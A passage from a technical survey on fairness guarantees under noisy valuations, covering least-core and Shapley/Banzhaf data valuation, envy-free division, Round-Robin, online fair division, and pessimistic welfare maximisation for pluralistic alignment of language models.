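In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) draw coalitions at random from a distribution and learn the exact value of each. Their algorithm finds the smallest total payment that gives every sampled coalition at least its value. With high probability, the resulting payments have only a small chance δ of failing to satisfy a new coalition drawn from the same distribution. The algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples because it fits one number per player. The total payment never exceeds the minimum that would satisfy every coalition. Without such a limit, the problem would be trivial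 in games where adding players never lowers a coalition's value, because paying each player v(N) would satisfy every coalition.

Noise in the sampled values adds to this error. By the theorem, x(S) ≥ v̂(S) in the estimated game for all but a fraction δ of coalitions, weighted by how likely the sampling is to draw them. The coalitions that meet this bound also satisfy x(S) ≥ v(S) − η. But the payments may have to rise. If ten players can each secure 0.10 alone, and the system overestimates each value by 0.01, it will pay out 1.10 when only 1 is available.

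Yan and Procaccia keep the total fixed and compute the least core of the sampled coalitions instead. They prove three results, where Δ is the probability that the procedure fails:

| Goal | Number of sampled coalitions |
|---|---|
| All but a fraction δ of coalitions fall short by no more than the least core allows | of order (n + log(1/Δ)) / δ² |
| The same, with an extra tolerance of ε | of order τ²(log n + log(1/Δ)) / (ε²δ²), where τ is the largest coalition value divided by the smallest |
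| All but a fraction δ of coalitions get within ε of their surplus under the nucleolus | at least of order 2^(n/3), for small ε and δ |

Ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives about 41,000 coalitions for 100 players with δ = Δ = 0.05. The second gives about 120 million if ε = 0.05 and τ = 10, and is smaller than the first only with more than about 660,000 players. That many is realistic if the players are training examples. The nucleolus would take on the order of a billion samples even for 90 players.

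So the nucleolus tolerates small errors in all the coalition values, but not missing values. The continuity theorem doesn't help with a coalition that nobody has examined, because the error in its value may be large.

The guarantees for the least core also have a serious gap. They cover most coalitions, but if the sampling is uniform, most coalitions contain about half the players, so the guarantees can miss small ones. Suppose 100 players share 1, and players 1 and 2 can secure 0.10 together. Any larger coalition that includes both can also secure 0.10, and all other coalitions short of the full group can secure nothing. The equal split gives the pair only 0.02. But a coalition gets less than it can secure only if it includes both players and has fewer than ten members, which is true of fewer than one in 10^19 coalitions. The equal split therefore passes the test for any realistic δ.

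The method in *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), a paper on attribution, includes each player in a sampled coalition with probability one half. It doesn't allow ε to be negative, and it selects the most equal division that fits the sample, which in this example would almost certainly be the equal split. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) proves the same type of guarantee for dividing credit among cooperating AI agents. If small minorities matter, a developer should sample small coalitions deliberately. Balcan and colleagues rely on the coalitions that have formed, assuming that past coalitions predict future ones. If no past coalition had more than two members, they expect the result would probably be stable against pairs. The guarantee would then not cover larger groups.

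### Ranking by Shapley and Banzhaf values

Machine learning researchers use these solutions to measure how much each training example contributes to a model. The players are the examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S. This accuracy is noisy because training involves random choices.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, computed Shapley values for images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, in five runs that differed only in the random seed used for training. The rankings from different runs were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of about 0.038. For any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in one run's top k% were also in the top k% of all the other runs.

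The bound of 2η is still correct, but it stays the same as the number of players grows and a typical share shrinks. The Shapley values of 1,000 examples, for instance, add up to the accuracy of the full model, so they average less than 0.001. An error of 0.01 in the accuracies can therefore be much larger than the differences between examples.

Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over all coalitions of the other players with equal weight. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each coalition size, so the few very small and very large coalitions count heavily. With 20 players and independent errors of standard deviation σ in the value of every coalition except the empty and full ones, a player's Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.075σ, compared with 0.002σ for the Banzhaf value.

 

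"Data Banzhaf" proves that the Banzhaf value has the largest *safety margin* in a family of rules that includes the Shapley value. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise, measured by its Euclidean length across all coalitions, that can reverse the ranking of two training examples whose contributions clearly differ. Small errors spread over all coalitions add up to a large Euclidean length, and the Banzhaf value averages out such errors well.

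The Banzhaf value loses this advantage if we measure noise by η instead. Suppose example i contributes more than example j by an average of at least τ at every coalition size. An error of η changes each of these averages by at most 2η, so every rule in the family keeps the right order if η is below τ/2. In the worst case, when every error favours j, an η of τ/2 cancels a lead of exactly τ under any of these rules. The Banzhaf value therefore helps against random training noise, but not against a consistent bias towards certain players.

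It also takes fewer samples to estimate, because every sampled coalition can be used in every player's estimate. The estimate for player i is the average value of the sampled coalitions that include i minus the average value of those that don't.

Comparisons between the Shapley value and the least core have had mixed results. The usual test removes the highest-scoring examples and measures how quickly the model gets worse. With a budget of 50,000 coalition evaluations, *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) found that the least core identified more important examples on some datasets, while the Shapley value did better on another. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), a new variant of the least core beat both the Shapley value and the most equal least-core division in nearly all comparisons. These tests measure how well a score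 predicts a model's accuracy, not whether each coalition gets what it could secure alone.

The Banzhaf value is less suitable for dividing a fixed total, because its shares need not add up to v(N). In the three-player game with pairs worth 2/3, it gives each player 5/12, for a total of 1.25, but v(N) is only 1. Dividing every share by 1.25 gives each player 1/3, but this scaling factor also depends on the noisy values.

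## Envy-freeness and proportional shares with inaccurate valuations

In cooperative games with money, a unit of money is assumed to be worth the same to everyone. A food bank can't assume this about donations, because one pantry may have far more use for a truckload of vegetables than another. The standard fairness criteria for such problems measure each person's share by that person's own valuations.

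Suppose n people divide m items, and each person values a bundle at the sum of their values for the items in it. If v_i(A_j) is person i's value for the bundle that person j gets, then i's *envy* of j is

v_i(A_j) − v_i(A_i).

A division is *envy-free* if no one values another person's bundle more than their own. It is *proportional* if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the total value they place on the items. When all the items are divided, an envy-free division is always proportional, because each person values their own bundle at least as much as the average bundle. With two people, the criteria are equivalent. As Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, if one of the two values the other's bundle at r more than their own, they fall short of half the total value by r/2.

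Unlike maximin, these criteria don't need a common scale, since they compare each person's values only with that person's other values.

In this section, η is the largest error in anyone's value for a single item, unless stated otherwise. The errors add up within a bundle.

### Slack

Suppose two people divide four items, and person 1 gets the first two. Here are two possible sets of estimates for person 1:

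| Estimated values of the four items | Own bundle | Other bundle | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each value can be off by η, so the difference between the bundles can be off by 4η. With a slack of 0.60, person 1 is truly free of envy for any η up to 0.15. With no slack, any error in the wrong direction creates envy.

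However, that envy is at most 4η. In general, if a division is envy-free on the estimates, i's true envy of j is at most η times the number of items in their two bundles. Approximate envy-freeness therefore passes the persistence test, unlike strong Pareto optimality, but the tolerance grows with the number of items. If two people divide 1,000 items and η = 0.01, the envy could reach 10.

Even with exact values, an envy-free division may not exist, for example if there is only one item. A common substitute is *envy-freeness up to one item*, which requires that any envy one person has of another would disappear if some single item were removed from the other person's bundle.

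### When the true values are random

*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much envy is unavoidable under several kinds of error. In the easiest case, every true value is an independent draw from one distribution and every error is an independent draw from another. Each item goes to the person with the highest estimated value for it. If the number of items m is large enough relative to the number of people n, the allocation is envy-free with probability at least 1 − O(1/m). The true values must come from a continuous distribution, but the errors can come from any distribution.

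The proof works because a high estimate is evidence of a high true value, however noisy the estimates are, so on average people value the items they win strictly more than the items they lose. Everyone wins about m/n items, so the expected slack grows in proportion to m, while random variation grows only in proportion to √m.

If two people's values are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and those values are known exactly, about 320 items are enough to make it 98% likely that a given person feels no envy. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, ten times the spread of the true values, it takes about 33,000 items.

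This result depends on everyone having the same distribution of values and errors. If the system greatly overestimated all of one person's values, that person would receive almost everything.

Dang and colleagues also consider worst-case errors of up to η. Each item's values are still random, but one person can value everything more than another, and people's values can be correlated. The algorithm uses linear programming to find a fractional division in which, according to the estimates, everyone prefers their own share by a wide margin. It then assigns each item at random, using the fractions as probabilities. If η is below a constant that depends on the distribution, the chance of any envy shrinks exponentially as m grows.

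The theorem requires, roughly, that no two people have proportional values. A cake-cutting result by Julius Barbanel then implies that some division gives everyone a slack proportional to m. Estimation errors reduce this slack by at most mη, and random assignment reduces it by an amount of order √m.

Suppose half the items are worth 0.60 to person 1 and 0.40 to person 2, and the other half are worth the reverse. Giving each person their favourites leaves both with a slack of 0.10m, which is enough for any η below 0.10. If the values were 0.51 and 0.49, η would have to be below 0.01. If the two people had identical values, neither could have slack without the other envying them.

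### Round-Robin under worst-case errors

If both the values and the errors can be as unfavourable as possible, Dang and colleagues recommend *Round-Robin*, in which people take turns and each turn goes to the remaining item with that person's highest estimate. Let b be the most that any item can be worth to anyone. They prove that

maximum envy ≤ 2η⌈m/n⌉ + b,

where ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up.

1. On the estimates, each item that person i picks is at least as good as the item that person j picks next. So i doesn't appear to envy j if we ignore j's first pick.
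2. Each bundle contains at most ⌈m/n⌉ items. Errors of η per item can therefore shift the comparison by at most 2η⌈m/n⌉.
3. Adding back j's first pick raises the envy by at most b.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a maximum envy below 2ηm/n. Suppose every estimate is 1/2. The two largest bundles together contain at least 2m/n items. The owner of the smaller one may truly value their own items at 1/2 − η each and the other person's at 1/2 + η each, in which case their envy is at least 2ηm/n.

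Round-Robin's guarantee is therefore within about one item's value of the best possible. With 10 people, 10,000 items, η = 0.01 and b = 1, its upper bound on envy is 21, and the lower bound is 20. With 100 items, the bounds are 1.2 and 0.2, so the one item's value adds more to Round-Robin's bound than the errors do. No rule can avoid this extra envy in every case, since a single item that everyone values at 1 creates an envy of 1 even with exact values.

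According to the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), Round-Robin depends only on which remaining item each person likes best. If each person's values for any two items differ by more than 2η, errors can't change the picks, and the division is exactly envy-free up to one item.

Some guarantees require more information than rankings. When n people divide a set of items, a person's *maximin share* is the most they could secure by sorting the items into n bundles and receiving the worst one. According to the survey, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee everyone more than a fraction 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) of this share, which is 67% for two people and 34% for ten.

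Round-Robin also works well with pairwise comparisons, even though they determine each person's values only up to an unknown additive constant. Adding a positive constant to every item's value favours larger bundles, but Round-Robin gives everyone nearly the same number of items. Without j's first pick, j has no more items than i, so an unknown constant that is zero or positive can't increase i's envy beyond the bound.

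Dang and colleagues combine the two methods. Suppose each pair of items is selected for comparison with probability p, and each person compares every selected pair K times. With high probability, the errors then add an amount of order √(m·log m / (n²pK)) to the maximum envy. The paper states this as a bound on the total, but the total also includes Round-Robin's extra b, which more comparisons cannot remove.

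### Items that arrive one at a time

Round-Robin needs all the items at the start. Dang and colleagues also consider items that arrive one at a time, where the system must assign each item using estimates but then learns everyone's true value for it. Their online rule keeps the maximum envy to the order of

√n · (log(mn/δ) + mη)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If η is no more than log(mn/δ)/m, the envy grows only logarithmically with the number of items. This bound is not lower than Round-Robin's, because its error term is proportional to mη√n instead of mη/n. The advantage of the online rule is that it doesn't have to wait for later items.

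With two people, the rule records how much each person's true values for past items favour one bundle over the other. When a new item arrives, it estimates which assignment would reduce these imbalances and makes that assignment more likely. Large imbalances are then provably about as rare as extreme values of a normal distribution. For more than two people, the rule sends each item through a tree of two-way choices.

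Often a system learns an item's value only to the person who received it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024) study this case in *Honor Among Bandits*. In their setting, T items arrive, each of one of a few types, and the system chooses the probability of giving each type to each person. Procaccia et al. require fairness *in expectation*, so nobody may prefer another person's probabilities to their own.

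The algorithm first gives away T^(2/3) items, with each person equally likely to receive each one, which is fair whatever people's values are. It then chooses probabilities that maximize total welfare while remaining fair for every set of values consistent with the data. The loss of welfare from this requirement is at most proportional to γ, because some nearly optimal choice either satisfies each fairness condition with slack γ or treats the people in that condition identically. With high probability, every round is fair and the total regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For envy-freeness, however, the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the number of people.

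The lower bound uses a fairness condition that holds with no slack. Suppose person 1 values two types of item at 2 and 3, and person 2 values both at 1. The best fair division gives person 2 everything of the first type and person 1 everything of the second, which leaves person 2 indifferent between the two bundles. If person 2 instead values the second type at 1.01, a fair division must give them about 0.5% of it. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 10,000 trials, and each trial gives person 2 an item worth about 2 more to person 1. With a million items, no algorithm can avoid a loss of roughly this size and be fair both when person 2 values the second type at 1 and when they value it at 1.01.

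Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* that requiring proportionality can lead to less regret than requiring envy-freeness. If each person's average values for the item types add up to 1, regret under proportionality is of order √T, while regret under envy-freeness is still of order T^(2/3). For a million items, that is about 1,000 compared with 10,000. Because the total is known, checking proportionality requires only a person's values for the items they receive. Checking envy-freeness also requires their values for the items other people receive, which the algorithm can estimate only by giving them items of those types.

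### How many noisy queries envy-freeness takes

Li and colleagues ask how many noisy ratings a system needs before it can find an exactly envy-free division between two people. Each query returns both people's values for one item, plus independent normal errors with a constant variance. True values lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ be a slack that some division gives both people at once. Ignoring logarithms, the number of queries required grows as

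m^2.5 / Δ².

A simple approach needs about m³/Δ² queries. It estimates each item's value to within about Δ/m, so the errors can't add up to more than Δ even if they all have the same sign. Li and colleagues' algorithm needs fewer queries by a factor of √m because independent errors partly cancel. It gives an item to person 1 if c times the item's estimated value to person 1 exceeds its estimated value to person 2, and it chooses c so that neither person envies the other much according to the estimates.

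A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the system queries q items once each and assigns the others by coin flip, which creates an imbalance of order √m. A typical queried item is worth about Δ/m more to one person than to the other. One noisy answer makes the right assignment more likely by only about Δ/m, so each queried item adds about (Δ/m)² to the slack. The total, q(Δ/m)², must exceed √m, so q must exceed roughly m^2.5/Δ². When Δ is well above m^(3/4), this is fewer than one query per item.

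The upper bound applies when Δ is at least m^(1/4)·log² m, which is about 850 for 10,000 items, and at most a small constant times m. The lower bound covers every Δ between 1 and m/2, even for algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers. When Δ is too small for the upper bound to apply, the true requirement therefore lies between m^2.5/Δ² and the m³/Δ² of the simple approach, which has to search every possible division. Li and colleagues suspect that these smaller values of Δ need a different kind of algorithm. They also leave open the case of three or more people, where it isn't clear how to combine the ratios between each pair's estimates.

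Fair division is far easier when people answer questions about their preferences exactly. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* that, for any fixed number of people, asking which of two bundles a person prefers a number of times proportional to log m is enough for envy-freeness up to one item, where m is the number of items. For a divisible cake, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026) achieves full envy-freeness with an expected number of exact queries that is polynomial in the number of people.

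### Fairness for every possible valuation

A system could avoid estimating values precisely by choosing a division whose fairness depends only on how each person ranks the parts of the good being divided. Aziz and Ye (2013) develop this idea in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*. The cake stands for any divisible good whose parts people value differently, such as time on a server. A division is *robust envy-free* if it remains envy-free however much people's values change, as long as each person still ranks the parts of the cake in the same order. *Robust proportionality* is defined in the same way.

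Suppose a cake has two halves, L and R:

| | Value of L | Value of R |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Person 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both people prefer L. Robust proportionality must hold even if R is worth almost nothing to either of them, so each must get half of L. It must also hold if R is worth almost as much as L, so each must get half of R too. Each person then receives exactly 0.50 of the total value.

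Both people would do better than under the equal split if person 1 took 70% of L and person 2 took the rest of the cake, giving them 0.63 and 0.58 respectively. The equal split is the only robust proportional division in this example, so no algorithm can always be both robust proportional and Pareto optimal. Aziz and Ye prove this for two or more people.

Most systems need much less than robustness to every valuation with the same ranking. The 70% division stays envy-free as long as no one's value for either half is off by more than about 0.11. Requiring fairness only for valuations within this margin of the estimates, as Procaccia and colleagues do with their confidence region, would allow this division and avoid the loss.

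### Keeping Pareto optimality as well

The 70% division is also strongly Pareto optimal. It stays optimal as long as person 1 values L more highly relative to R than person 2 does, and errors of 0.11 can't reverse that. So envy-freeness and strong Pareto optimality can both hold exactly under noise if the two people's valuations differ enough and the system chooses a division with slack.

A rule that isn't designed to leave slack in the fairness criteria may satisfy them with no margin for error. Aziz and Ye show that maximising Nash welfare gives a Pareto optimal and envy-free division of a cake when values are exact. In the example, this rule gives person 1 five-sixths of L and leaves person 2 with a share they value at exactly 0.50. Person 2 is then indifferent between the two shares, so a small error in the valuations can create envy.

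The violations stay small, though. Suppose two people are each estimated to value the whole cake at 1, and the estimates of their values for any piece are off by at most η. Envy is then at most 2η. By these estimates, each person gets between 0.50 and 1, so the earlier bound for the Nash bargaining solution implies that neither could gain more than 6η without the other losing.

In the special case where each person values every part of the cake they want at the same rate and the rest at zero, Aziz and Ye's algorithms achieve both robust envy-freeness and Pareto optimality.

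Much less is known about indivisible items. If values are drawn at random and known exactly, giving each item to the person who values it most is always Pareto optimal, and *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019) shows that, with enough items, it is also very likely to be envy-free, or at least envy-free up to one item. Dang and colleagues' theorem for random errors extends the envy-freeness result to noisy estimates, but the allocation may no longer be exactly Pareto optimal. Suppose person 1 values two items at 0.505 and 0.495, and person 2 values them at 0.495 and 0.505. Errors of 0.01 can cause each item to go to the wrong person, and both would then gain 0.01 by swapping.

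Pareto efficiency still holds approximately. By the earlier argument for weighted sums, switching to another division that hurts nobody can increase total value by at most 2mη.

There is no such bound for Round-Robin, which can be inefficient even with exact values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Person 2 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

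If person 1 picks first, they take items 1 and 3, worth 0.98 to them, and person 2 gets items 2 and 4, worth 0.40 to them. Giving person 1 items 2, 3 and 4 and person 2 item 1 would raise their utilities to 1.44 and 0.95, respectively, and neither would envy the other. Round-Robin's guarantee limits envy under worst-case errors, but it doesn't ensure that the division is even weakly Pareto optimal.

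## Guarantees when each group's preferences are learned separately

A developer can learn separate utilities for each person or group and combine them only when the system has to make a decision. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) builds a language model system that does this. It fits a small reward model to each person's comparisons. A "jury" of these models then ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Training one reward model on everyone's answers would also combine their preferences, but only implicitly. With separate models, the developer can choose the rule for combining preferences and see how much the system has learned about each group.

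### What the data can rule out

A *confidence set* contains all the utilities that fit the data well enough. The developer sets the cut-off for fit so that the set contains the true utilities with high probability, say 95%. In the running example, the set can contain every utility within η = 0.01 of its estimate. The estimates are (0.51, 0.10) for A, (0.50, 0.90) for B and (0.20, 1.00) for C.

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Dominance is certain if it holds for all utilities in the confidence set, possible if it holds for some of them, and ruled out if it holds for none.

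| Comparison | Group 1's utilities | Group 2's utilities | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.49–0.51 against 0.50–0.52 | 0.89–0.91 against 0.09–0.11 | possible |
| C over A | 0.19–0.21 against 0.50–0.52 | 0.99–1.00 against 0.09–0.11 | ruled out |
| C over B | 0.19–0.21 against 0.49–0.51 | 0.99–1.00 against 0.89–0.91 | ruled out |
| B over C | 0.49–0.51 against 0.19–0.21 | 0.89–0.91 against 0.99–1.00 | ruled out |

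A can't dominate B or C, because group 2's utility for A is far too low. Nothing dominates B or C under any utilities in the set, so both are *necessarily* Pareto optimal in the strong sense. A is only *possibly* Pareto optimal. If group 1's estimate for A were 0.47, B would certainly dominate A.

If the system chooses only from the necessarily optimal options, its choice is strongly Pareto optimal, with no tolerance needed, whenever the true utilities are in the confidence set. Strong Pareto optimality otherwise lacks such an exact guarantee under noise. The system can reject A without proving that B dominates it, which no amount of data would establish.

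The drawback is that sometimes no option qualifies. In the earlier example, X and Y are estimated at 0.51 and 0.509 for everyone, so each may dominate the other. The developer can then check how much a group could gain from a switch that hurts no one. Moving from X to Y could give a group at most 0.019, whereas moving from A to B could give group 2 up to 0.82. By the earlier argument for positive weights, choosing the option with the highest estimated average limits the largest such gain to 2η times the number of groups.

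Separate ranges for each option's value can also obscure differences that the data establish. Comparisons may show that group 2 values C more than B by 0.08 to 0.12, even if the value of each is uncertain by 0.10. B then cannot dominate C, even though their ranges overlap.

### The cost of checking

A developer can check every pair of options when the list is short. But if each option is a way of assigning 20 items to 20 people, one each, there are about 2.4 quintillion options. *Pareto Optimal Allocation under Uncertain Preferences* (Aziz, de Haan and Rastegari, 2016) studies this assignment problem with probabilities attached to each person's possible rankings.

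In one example, person 1 ranks the items a, b, c with probability 0.6 and b, a, c with probability 0.4. Person 2 ranks them b, a, c, and person 3 ranks them c, b, a. Giving a to person 1, b to person 2 and c to person 3 is Pareto optimal with probability 1. If persons 1 and 2 swap items, the result is Pareto optimal with probability 0.4, because with probability 0.6 both would rather swap back.

When people's rankings are independent, a quick test shows whether an assignment is certain to be Pareto optimal. Each person points to every item they might prefer to their own. The assignment passes exactly when these arrows form no cycle, because a cycle is a trade that might benefit everyone in it. In the first assignment, persons 2 and 3 already have their favourites and point to nothing, so there is no cycle.

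Aziz and colleagues find that related questions differ greatly in difficulty:

- An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a *given* assignment is possibly or certainly Pareto optimal.
- Deciding whether *any* certainly optimal assignment exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is true even if there are only two possible combinations of rankings.
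- Computing the exact probability that an assignment is optimal is #P-complete, a class of hard counting problems, when the rankings are independent. It becomes tractable if only a few people's rankings are uncertain.

A developer can therefore certify an assignment that some other method proposes, but searching for one that will pass may be infeasible.

### Maximising welfare in the worst plausible case

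Instead of comparing options pair by pair, a system can use the confidence sets to maximise a welfare function. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, do this for M groups that each compare n pairs of responses:

1. *Learn the utilities.* Each group's utility is a weighted sum of d features, such as a pretrained language model's internal representation of the response. The weights differ between groups, but all of them are combinations of the same r patterns, where r is much smaller than d. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate these patterns.
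2. *Build a confidence set for each group.* It contains all weights close enough to the estimate. The set is narrow in directions that the group's comparisons tested often and wide in the others.
3. *Score each policy pessimistically.* A policy is a rule for choosing responses. Its score is the lowest welfare that any utilities in the confidence sets would give it.
4. *Choose the policy with the highest score.*

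Pessimism guards against choosing an option only because its utilities are poorly estimated. Let η_x be the largest error in any group's utility for option x, and let x* be the truly best option by average or minimum utility. The pessimistic score of x* is at most 2η_x* below its true welfare. The chosen option scores at least as high as x*, and its true welfare is no lower than its score, so the regret is at most 2η_x*, even if the estimates for other options are off by 0.50. If the system maximises the estimates directly, the regret bound also depends on the error for the chosen option.

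For all three of the utilitarian average, Nash welfare and the minimum, Zhong and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ K · C* · √[ (r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n ],

where K is a constant. C* measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is large if that policy's responses depend on features that some group's comparisons rarely varied. If only one comparison in a hundred varies such a feature, C* can be ten times as large as with full coverage. The worst-covered group determines C* for everyone.

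Nash welfare can match the other two here because a constant is added to every utility. This keeps the utilities well above zero, where Nash welfare is stable. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that changing the constant may change which policy is best.

Sharing patterns helps most when there are many groups. With d = 1,000, r = 3, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the expression in round brackets is about 81, compared with roughly 1,000 if each group's weights were learned alone. This makes the bound on regret about 3.5 times smaller, ignoring constants. But the theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so every group must still supply well over 1,000 comparisons.

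In simulations with 24 groups, nine responses and between 150 and 3,000 comparisons from the smaller groups, the joint method always had less regret in Nash welfare than learning each group's utilities independently.

The Nash version also guarantees a proportional form of strong Pareto optimality. No other deterministic policy can be at least as good for every group and more than 1 + τ times as good for one of them, where τ is at most of order M times the bound on regret. The factor M appears because Nash welfare takes an M-th root, which shrinks the effect of a large gain to a single group. If the chosen policy has a Nash welfare of 0.50 and the best possible is 0.51, one group could gain at most 4% without any other group losing when M = 2, but it could become seven times as well off when M = 100. For the utilitarian version, if regret is R, no group can gain more than M·R unless another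 loses. The egalitarian version has only the weak guarantee that no switch raises every group's utility by more than R.

The method extends to groups with cyclic preferences. The system then averages the groups' preference margins for each pair of responses and picks a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats by much. If each group's preferences are transitive, Zhong and colleagues also bound the probability of picking a response that every group finds no better than some alternative. This bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), but it can't hold with the same constant for near-ties. If every group prefers a to b only very slightly, n comparisons aren't enough to tell which is better, so no method can reliably avoid the worse one.

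### Computation and strategic answers

Step 4 takes a lot of computation for welfare functions other than the average, and changing the welfare function means training again. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reduces this computation by repeatedly moving the policy towards the nearest point in the set of utility combinations whose power mean reaches a target. Each move only requires maximising a weighted sum. Developers who already have one model per objective can do this without new training by raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The method saves computing time but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

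A more serious problem is that people may not answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single person can make pessimistic utilitarian welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, this person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But with k people, a method that never rewards dishonesty can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

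Their compromise takes the median of people's weights for each feature and then applies pessimism. This leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person answers more questions. The regret bound includes a term of order √(d/k), so the system needs many people as well as many answers from each. The result assumes that policies can adjust the average level of each feature independently, which is unrealistic if, for example, longer responses are also more detailed.

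### Groups with little data

A natural objection to pessimism is that it penalises groups about which the system knows little. Whether it does depends on *where* the uncertainty lies. Suppose all of group 2's utilities are uncertain by 0.25, and group 1's are known exactly:

| Option | Estimated utilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| X | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.25) |
| Y | (0.45, 0.60) | (0.45, 0.35) |

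X has the higher average in both columns. It also has the higher Nash welfare and minimum on the estimates, but Y scores higher on both in the worst case, because group 2 then appears badly off. Using the worst case here helps group 2, which has little data.

The objection is right if the group has little data about the options it likes most. Suppose the estimates are (0.50, 0.40) for Z and (0.45, 0.80) for W, and only group 2's utility for W is uncertain, by 0.45. All three welfare functions rank W higher on the estimates, but they rank Z higher on the worst-case values, where W is worth only (0.45, 0.35). If the estimates are correct, choosing Z over W loses group 2 0.40 and gains group 1 0.05. Such a loss is likely when the responses that people compare were written with the majority in mind. The bound on regret doesn't exclude it, because the best option is the one with poor coverage.

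The simplest response is to collect more ratings from group 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, nine ratings determine the group's mean utility for W to within about 0.45 with 95% confidence, and 16 ratings determine it to within about 0.34. If the estimate stays at 0.80, those seven extra ratings make W win under all three welfare functions.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, choose useful comparisons by pairing a response that the current policy is likely to give with a random alternative. For 20 candidate responses, their guarantee then requires a tenth as many comparisons as it would with random pairs. The error for each group still depends on how many of its members the developer samples. In a random sample, the error bound for a group that makes up 1% of the population is about ten times the bound for the whole population.

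Brodkey and colleagues' system gives different groups different responses, so it doesn't need to make one collective decision. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best single lottery was worth 8% more to it than what it received, compared with 28% more under a method that ignored groups. But members of a group can also disagree. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 5, the system can guarantee a group only about 40% of its best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. The guarantee is much better if nearly all members share a favourite response.

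Borrowing information from other groups reduces the data needed from each one. In Freedman's system, each person's reward model is a weighted sum of a few shared components, so adding a new person means fitting only that person's weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. The method works only if the shared components cover what the new person cares about. Otherwise, the confidence set may be narrow and still miss the true utilities.

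Pessimism can also protect a group directly. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise one population's utility subject to a minimum average utility for a protected group. Their conservative version accepts a policy only if there is enough data to certify that it meets this minimum, so having less data about the protected group makes the requirement stricter. In the example, however, a minimum of 0.38 would allow Z and exclude W, so the group would be guaranteed an acceptable result but not its best one. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring an improvement over an existing policy, instead of an absolute minimum, avoids having to choose a zero point.

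### Statements written by a language model

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to summarise a group's opinions in a short list of statements, so the options don't have to exist in advance. The model writes statements that many people should agree with and predicts how much each person would agree with them.

The list of statements should represent people proportionally. The system assigns each person to one statement, and longer statements represent proportionally more people. For example, if 100 people share a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. If any 20 of them would all rate the same 20-word statement 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 6, the fairness criterion, *balanced justified representation*, requires that at least one of them be assigned to a statement they rate 5 or higher.

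Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, prove what happens to this criterion when the model makes mistakes. Predicted ratings can be off by η. The statements it writes may get only a fraction γ of the best possible support, measured at a rating up to λ lower than requested. The model may also consider only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. Two things then change:

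- A group must be 1/(γμ) times as large before the guarantee applies to it.
- Its members' ratings may fall short by a further 2η + λ.

With γ = 0.8, μ = 0.9, η = 1 and λ = 0, the guarantee covers groups of 28 instead of 20. If all 28 would rate some 20-word statement at 5, they can't all end up with statements they rate below 3. The threshold drops by 2 because the estimation error η counts twice, as in the earlier bounds. No algorithm can improve on 2η + λ in general, and the factor 1/(γμ) is close to the best possible for lists with many statements.

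The guarantee weakens gradually only because Boehmer and colleagues changed the procedure. The procedure starts at the highest rating and requests a statement that many people would rate at least that highly. If enough people are predicted to agree, it adds the statement and removes the people it represents. Otherwise it moves down to a lower rating. With exact predictions, one request per rating and statement length is enough. With even slightly wrong predictions, every supporter could appear to fall just short each time, and everyone could end up with a statement they rate at 1. To prevent this, the new version also repeats the requests for all higher ratings at each step. It works without an estimate of how large the errors are.

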